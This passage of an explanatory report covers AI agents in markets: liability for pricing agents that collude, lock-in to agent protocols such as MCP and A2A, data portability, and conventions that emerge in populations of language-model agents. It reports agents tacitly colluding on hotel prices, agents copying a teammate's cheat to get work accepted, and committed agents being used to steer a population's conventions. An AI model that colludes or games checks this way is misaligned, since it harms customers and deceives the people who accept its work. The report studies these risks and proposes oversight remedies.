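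#### The supplier of a shared model

As with crowding, the model's supplier is better placed than a small hotel to test several copies together before release. Failing to do so would be a good reason to hold the supplier responsible, especially if it sells the model for setting prices.

Even this test would miss some cases. DeepSeek sellers captured only 24 per cent of the possible extra profit when competing with copies of themselves, but in markets with both DeepSeek and Gemini sellers, the sellers together captured 73 per cent. Each supplier could test its own model thoroughly and never see the combination that harms guests. Customers' instructions also affect the result. A supplier that collects competitors' private data and recommends prices to all of them, as RealPage allegedly did, contributes much more directly to the harm.

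#### The market's operator

If the hotels sell through one booking site, the site sees every price and doesn't need to know why the agents chose it. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least the extra profit from colluding. Each hotel gains $1,200 a night by colluding, so a site that detected collusion one night in four would have to fine each hotel at least $4,800 for each night it detected. The site could also show cheaper hotels first, which would make undercutting more profitable.

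But the site may profit from the high prices. With a 15 per cent commission, it would earn about $2,350 a night at $205 a room and $1,960 at $133. The law would probably have to require it to intervene, and hotels would need a way to appeal, because a local festival can also make prices rise together. Osmond (2026), in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, argues for "institutional liability", in which public, auditable rules for agents provide evidence of who is responsible. These rules would help to show whether a site had enforced them, but not whether they were good enough.

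The case for holding the operator responsible is stronger when agents copy cheating, because the operator decides which work to accept. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and ensuring that honest agents' warnings arrive before acceptance. An employer that tested one agent alone would usually have seen nothing wrong. The model's supplier could have tested how it behaves when it sees a teammate's cheat, and the results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that a model can resist copying it.

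Many markets have no single operator. If the hotels sell rooms only through their own websites, a competition authority may be the only body able to examine all four agents together. In Britain, the CMA can investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that any company broke the law. Such changes could lower prices for future guests, but those who had already paid $205 would get nothing back.

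## Whether people can leave a shared system once their agents depend on it

An investigation by a competition authority can take more than a year, so a customer's quickest protection is often to leave. A guest can try another booking site, and a company that dislikes one protocol can adopt another. But leaving is hard if everyone they deal with stays.

Economists trace this kind of lock-in to two main sources. One is network effects, which make a product more attractive when many others already use it. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found in 1985 that a firm with a large network often opposes compatibility with its rivals, even when customers as a whole would benefit, because compatibility would let a small rival's customers reach everyone on the large firm's network.

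The other source is path dependence, where the outcome depends on early events and not only on which product is better. Paul David's example, also from 1985, was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. In a model that Brian Arthur published in 1989, people choose one at a time, in random order, between two technologies. Some prefer one technology and some the other, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. If chance gives one a large enough early lead, even people who would have preferred the other choose it, and from then on everyone does.

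Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence that a better keyboard existed was poor. They also argued that if a standard is much worse than an alternative, someone can make money by organising the switch to it. A small model shows when that could work.

### Why a worse protocol can survive

Suppose the agents of 100 companies all use an old protocol. Each company gains $1 a year from every other company it can reach, plus $20 from the protocol's own features. A new protocol has features worth $50 a year, but it is incompatible with the old one, and switching costs $10 once. (All the figures are invented.)

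If everyone stays, each company gains 20 + 99 = $119 in the first year. If everyone moves, each gains 50 + 99 − 10 = $139. A company that moves alone gains only $40, because it can't reach anyone. If m other companies have already moved, moving pays when

50 + m − 10 > 20 + (99 − m),

which is true once m is at least 40.

| Other companies on the new protocol | Gain from staying | Gain from moving |
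|---|---|---|
| 0 | $119 | $40 |
| 20 | $99 | $60 |
| 39 | $80 | $79 |
| 40 | $79 | $80 |
| 99 | $20 | $139 |

The old protocol therefore stays in use, although all 100 companies would prefer the new one. If a single firm owned the old protocol, it could charge each company almost $79 for the year without any of them choosing to leave on its own.

The new protocol's owner could break the deadlock by paying companies to move. If each company assumed that nobody would follow it, the first would want $79, the second $77 and the fortieth $1, for a total of $1,600. The rest would then move for nothing. The companies would together gain $2,000 in the first year, so the owner could in principle recover its money, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. But the owner would then have 100 customers who couldn't easily leave.

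The companies could also agree to move together. If 41 of them did, the other 59 would have a reason to follow, but until they did, each of the 41 would gain $80 instead of $119. A group would need 81 members to be better off even if no others followed.

### Who runs the protocols that agents share

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and databases. Agent2Agent (A2A), which came from Google, lets agents from different companies work together. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to contact it, and another agent can read the card and hand over a task.

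Both protocols have moved from the companies that created them to the Agentic AI Foundation, which launched in December 2025 and operates under the Linux Foundation. By October 2026 it had 305 member organisations and, by its own account, had grown from three projects to ten (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Adoption of MCP and A2A looks large, though the available figures are indirect. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports almost half a billion downloads a month of MCP's main software libraries, but this overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same library repeatedly. More than 150 organisations back A2A, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services, according to *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026). Neither figure measures how often agents use the protocols to deal with other companies.

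The A2A project says that neutral governance lets engineers build systems "without platform lock-in". This is true in the narrow sense that A2A's licence lets anyone copy and change the protocol, so no company can take it away or start charging for it. But a group that publishes its own version starts with no users, like the new protocol in the model. Open governance therefore protects people who can't leave from some kinds of abuse, but doesn't make leaving much easier.

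An open protocol can also have many contributors but be controlled by a smaller group. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 people have contributed to MCP. Anyone can bring an idea to a working group, but a group of core maintainers helps decide which proposals enter the next version (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). Soria Parra, one of the two lead maintainers, works for Anthropic. A company with staff in such positions has more influence than one that only sends suggestions, though this does not show that Anthropic gets the decisions it wants.

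MCP and A2A mostly do different jobs today, though they may come to overlap. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent messaging and agent identity among MCP's priorities. If the two protocols began to compete, companies would have to guess which one their partners would choose, or pay to support both.

Shopping and payment protocols are much less entrenched. AP2, for example, is a system of signed permissions that Google gave to the FIDO Alliance. A shop that dropped it would probably lose few orders today, because most agents still buy through shops' ordinary web pages. The shop would find it much harder to stop taking the cards that AP2 purchases often use, because so many customers already carry them.

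### What a user leaves behind

An open standard may not be enough to let people leave a shared system easily. Anyone can run a mail server, but a person who leaves Gmail loses the address her friends and bank have for her. Someone who changes agents could face similar losses, even if both agents use the same protocols.

#### Memory

A new agent lacks the information the old one has gathered about its user. Kapoor and colleagues expect separate agents for email, groceries and investments to merge into a single "digital concierge", which they think would be harder to leave than a website. They noted that in 2025 ChatGPT could already refer to all of a user's past conversations, and Gemini could draw on her search history.

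They argue that this loss occurs but don't measure it, and it may be smaller than they fear. A new agent that can read the mother's old emails and bookings might work out within minutes that she avoids early flights. Knowledge that exists only in the old agent's records, such as the reasons she gave for rejecting a hotel, is harder to recover.

EU data protection law gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format. Regulators interpret this to include records of their activity, but not the conclusions the company draws from those records. Someone switching to another agent could therefore get a copy of her past conversations, but the provider would not have to include its inference that she will pay $50 more to avoid changing planes.

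#### Reputation

Sellers who leave a marketplace can copy their reviews, but they can't easily prove the reviews are genuine. Suppose a seller's agent has completed 4,000 sales on one marketplace without a complaint. If it moves to another, buyers there have no reason to trust a list the seller supplies. The old marketplace could sign the record so that others could check it, but doing so would help the seller leave. An A2A agent card doesn't solve this, because it describes what an agent can do, not how it has behaved. None of the foundation's ten projects is a shared reputation system.

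#### Business processes

A company may have written hundreds of instructions for one provider's agents. Two of the foundation's newest projects should make those instructions easier to move to another provider. Anthropic's Agent Skills is a format for packaging instructions and scripts so that different agents can load them. OpenAI's Open Responses gives software a common way to send requests to different companies' models, with what the foundation calls "minimal translation".

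The same instructions can lead to different results with another model. In Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments, the buyer's share of the gain depended heavily on the model's developer. A company could move all its purchasing instructions to a new provider and still pay its suppliers more. It would have to retest its whole process, which may cost more than rewriting the software.

### How groups of agents settle on a convention

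People choose protocols deliberately, but agents that deal with one another repeatedly can also develop habits that nobody chose, such as how to word an offer. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this by repeatedly pairing agents at random from a group of 24 copies of a model. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

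Every group eventually agreed on one letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Testing a single agent would not have revealed which letter the groups would settle on. When the choice was only between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 51 per cent of the time, close to chance. Yet all 40 Llama 3.1 groups settled on M, because small differences in how agents reacted to their first few games pushed every group the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups were less predictable. They settled on one letter in 26 runs and the other in 14, which is closer to Arthur's model, where luck plays a role.

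The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always chose the other one. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest. The "stronger" letter is the one that groups of that model tended to choose on their own.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn the stronger letter | Needed to overturn the weaker letter |
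|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, so that convention was never stable. With Llama 2, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group.

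The number of committed agents needed also depends on their position in the network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents in a network where a few had many partners and most had only a few. Committed agents typically needed to make up only 3 per cent of the population if they were in the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they were in the positions with the fewest partners.

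A large booking site's agent would be one of the best-connected agents in a travel market. If it always insisted on the same wording for refund terms, thousands of other agents might adopt that wording. This could quickly spread a clear definition of "refundable", or one that favors the site. An attacker could use the same method, and its agents' messages might look ordinary.

The network also affected which convention the agents adopted. Groups of 100,000 agents with behaviour copied from GPT-4o always chose "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but always chose "he" when each agent had only four fixed partners.

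Both studies are much better evidence about habits than about protocols. The letters were equally good, agents could switch without penalty, and they soon forgot the past, whereas a company in the adoption model has to pay to move and loses its existing partners. Passaro and colleagues ran their simulation on responses that an earlier study had recorded from four older models for each possible memory, rather than querying a model at every step. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites warnings that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations. The thresholds are therefore poor guides to how many companies it would take to replace MCP. The experiments do show that a habit shared by many agents can be fragile, and that its strength depends on the model.

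### Whether agents can translate between systems

Marro and Torr (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents will remove much of this lock-in. Connecting two incompatible services used to take programmers weeks. An agent can read both services' documentation, work out that one's "arrival_date" is the other's "check-in", and write the code that converts between them. If a service offers no interface for software, the agent can use its web pages as a person would. On WebArena, a test of such tasks, the best agent score rose from 9 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in January 2026, compared with 78 per cent for people.

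In the adoption model, a translator between the old and new protocols could make switching much easier. Suppose companies on different protocols can deal with each other through the translator, but each such connection is worth only part of the usual $1. If the translator preserves at least 80 cents, the first company gains by moving alone. If it preserves 50 cents, a company gains by moving only once 30 others have moved, compared with 40 without a translator.

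Small errors can quickly use up that margin. If a booking takes 20 messages and the translator gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of bookings go through without an error. At 98 per cent, only 67 per cent do, and the first company would no longer gain by moving alone. (This assumes that errors are independent and that a single error spoils a booking.)

Some errors would also go unnoticed. A translator might convert one airline's "flexible" fare, which allows changes for a fee, into another system's "refundable" fare. The booking would seem fine until the family tried to cancel it. Marro and Torr warn that agents can invent such matches or leave out important fields. They also warn that a small change to a web page can break a connection in ways that are hard to trace.

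Marro and Torr also acknowledge that translation can create new dependencies. Each automatically written connector relies on a particular model, a prompt and the current design of two services. A company with 300 connectors that nobody has reviewed may be able to leave any one of its suppliers but be afraid to change the model that maintains the connectors. It would then be locked in to its agent instead of to the services. Marro and Torr consider these problems solvable and recommend recording how each connector was made, publishing tested templates, and using open models.

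The claim that agents make connections between services "effectively unavoidable" seems too strong. Amazon blocked Muse, which suggests that a platform can still make access difficult even if an agent can technically use its pages. Translation between services is more likely to succeed when both companies want it, such as two hotel chains with different booking systems, than when one is a platform that profits from keeping its customers.

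### Portable data and coordinated moves

Making data portable mainly reduces the cost of switching. In the adoption model, this helps little because a company's main loss is the partners it leaves behind. Even if switching were free instead of costing $10, the company would still wait until 35 others had moved. By contrast, if the mother's personal assistant can deal with any airline, it doesn't matter to her which assistant her neighbours use. Her old assistant's memory may then be the main thing keeping her from switching, and exporting it could remove most of the difficulty of leaving.

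Evidence from other markets is mixed. Marro and Torr cite research on online platforms in which lower switching costs went with more users changing services and stronger competition. They also cite a study that casts doubt on whether switching costs always weaken competition. This research did not examine agents' memories. A useful test would give people a new agent, some with an export from their old agent and some without, and compare how often each group corrects the new agent's choices.

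People who stay in a system because their partners use it need a way to move together. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, no driver could sensibly have changed sides alone, so the government set a date and everybody changed overnight. The American card networks used a gentler version of this method when they set a deadline for chip cards.

MCP's maintainers now plan changes in a similar way. The version they released in July 2026 removed the exchange of messages that used to begin each session, so some existing software has to change. *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a post on the foundation's blog, describes the version as a break with the earlier standard. The maintainers promise developers at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature marked as outdated. They also plan to release a new version every March and September, with test versions of the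 main software libraries six weeks earlier. A proposal that isn't ready will wait for the next release.

A timetable lets each company upgrade when it expects its partners to. It is too early to judge how well this works, since the first 12-month notice period has not ended. Upgrading is also easier than leaving MCP for a rival protocol, because the same maintainers control both the old and new versions. Companies that wanted to leave would have to find one another and agree on a date themselves.

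Governments can sometimes make it possible for people to leave a system without everyone else leaving too. In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose details of its protocols so that competitors' products could work with Windows. The Digital Markets Act requires large messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask, so a person can in principle change apps without persuading her friends to follow. Marro and Torr consider such rules useful but slow and narrow, and expect dominant companies to strengthen their positions before new rules take effect. A similar duty for agents would be easiest to write for basic functions, such as requesting a price or cancelling a booking. Reputation would be harder to cover, because a marketplace that had to accept every rival's reviews would have to accept fake reviews too.
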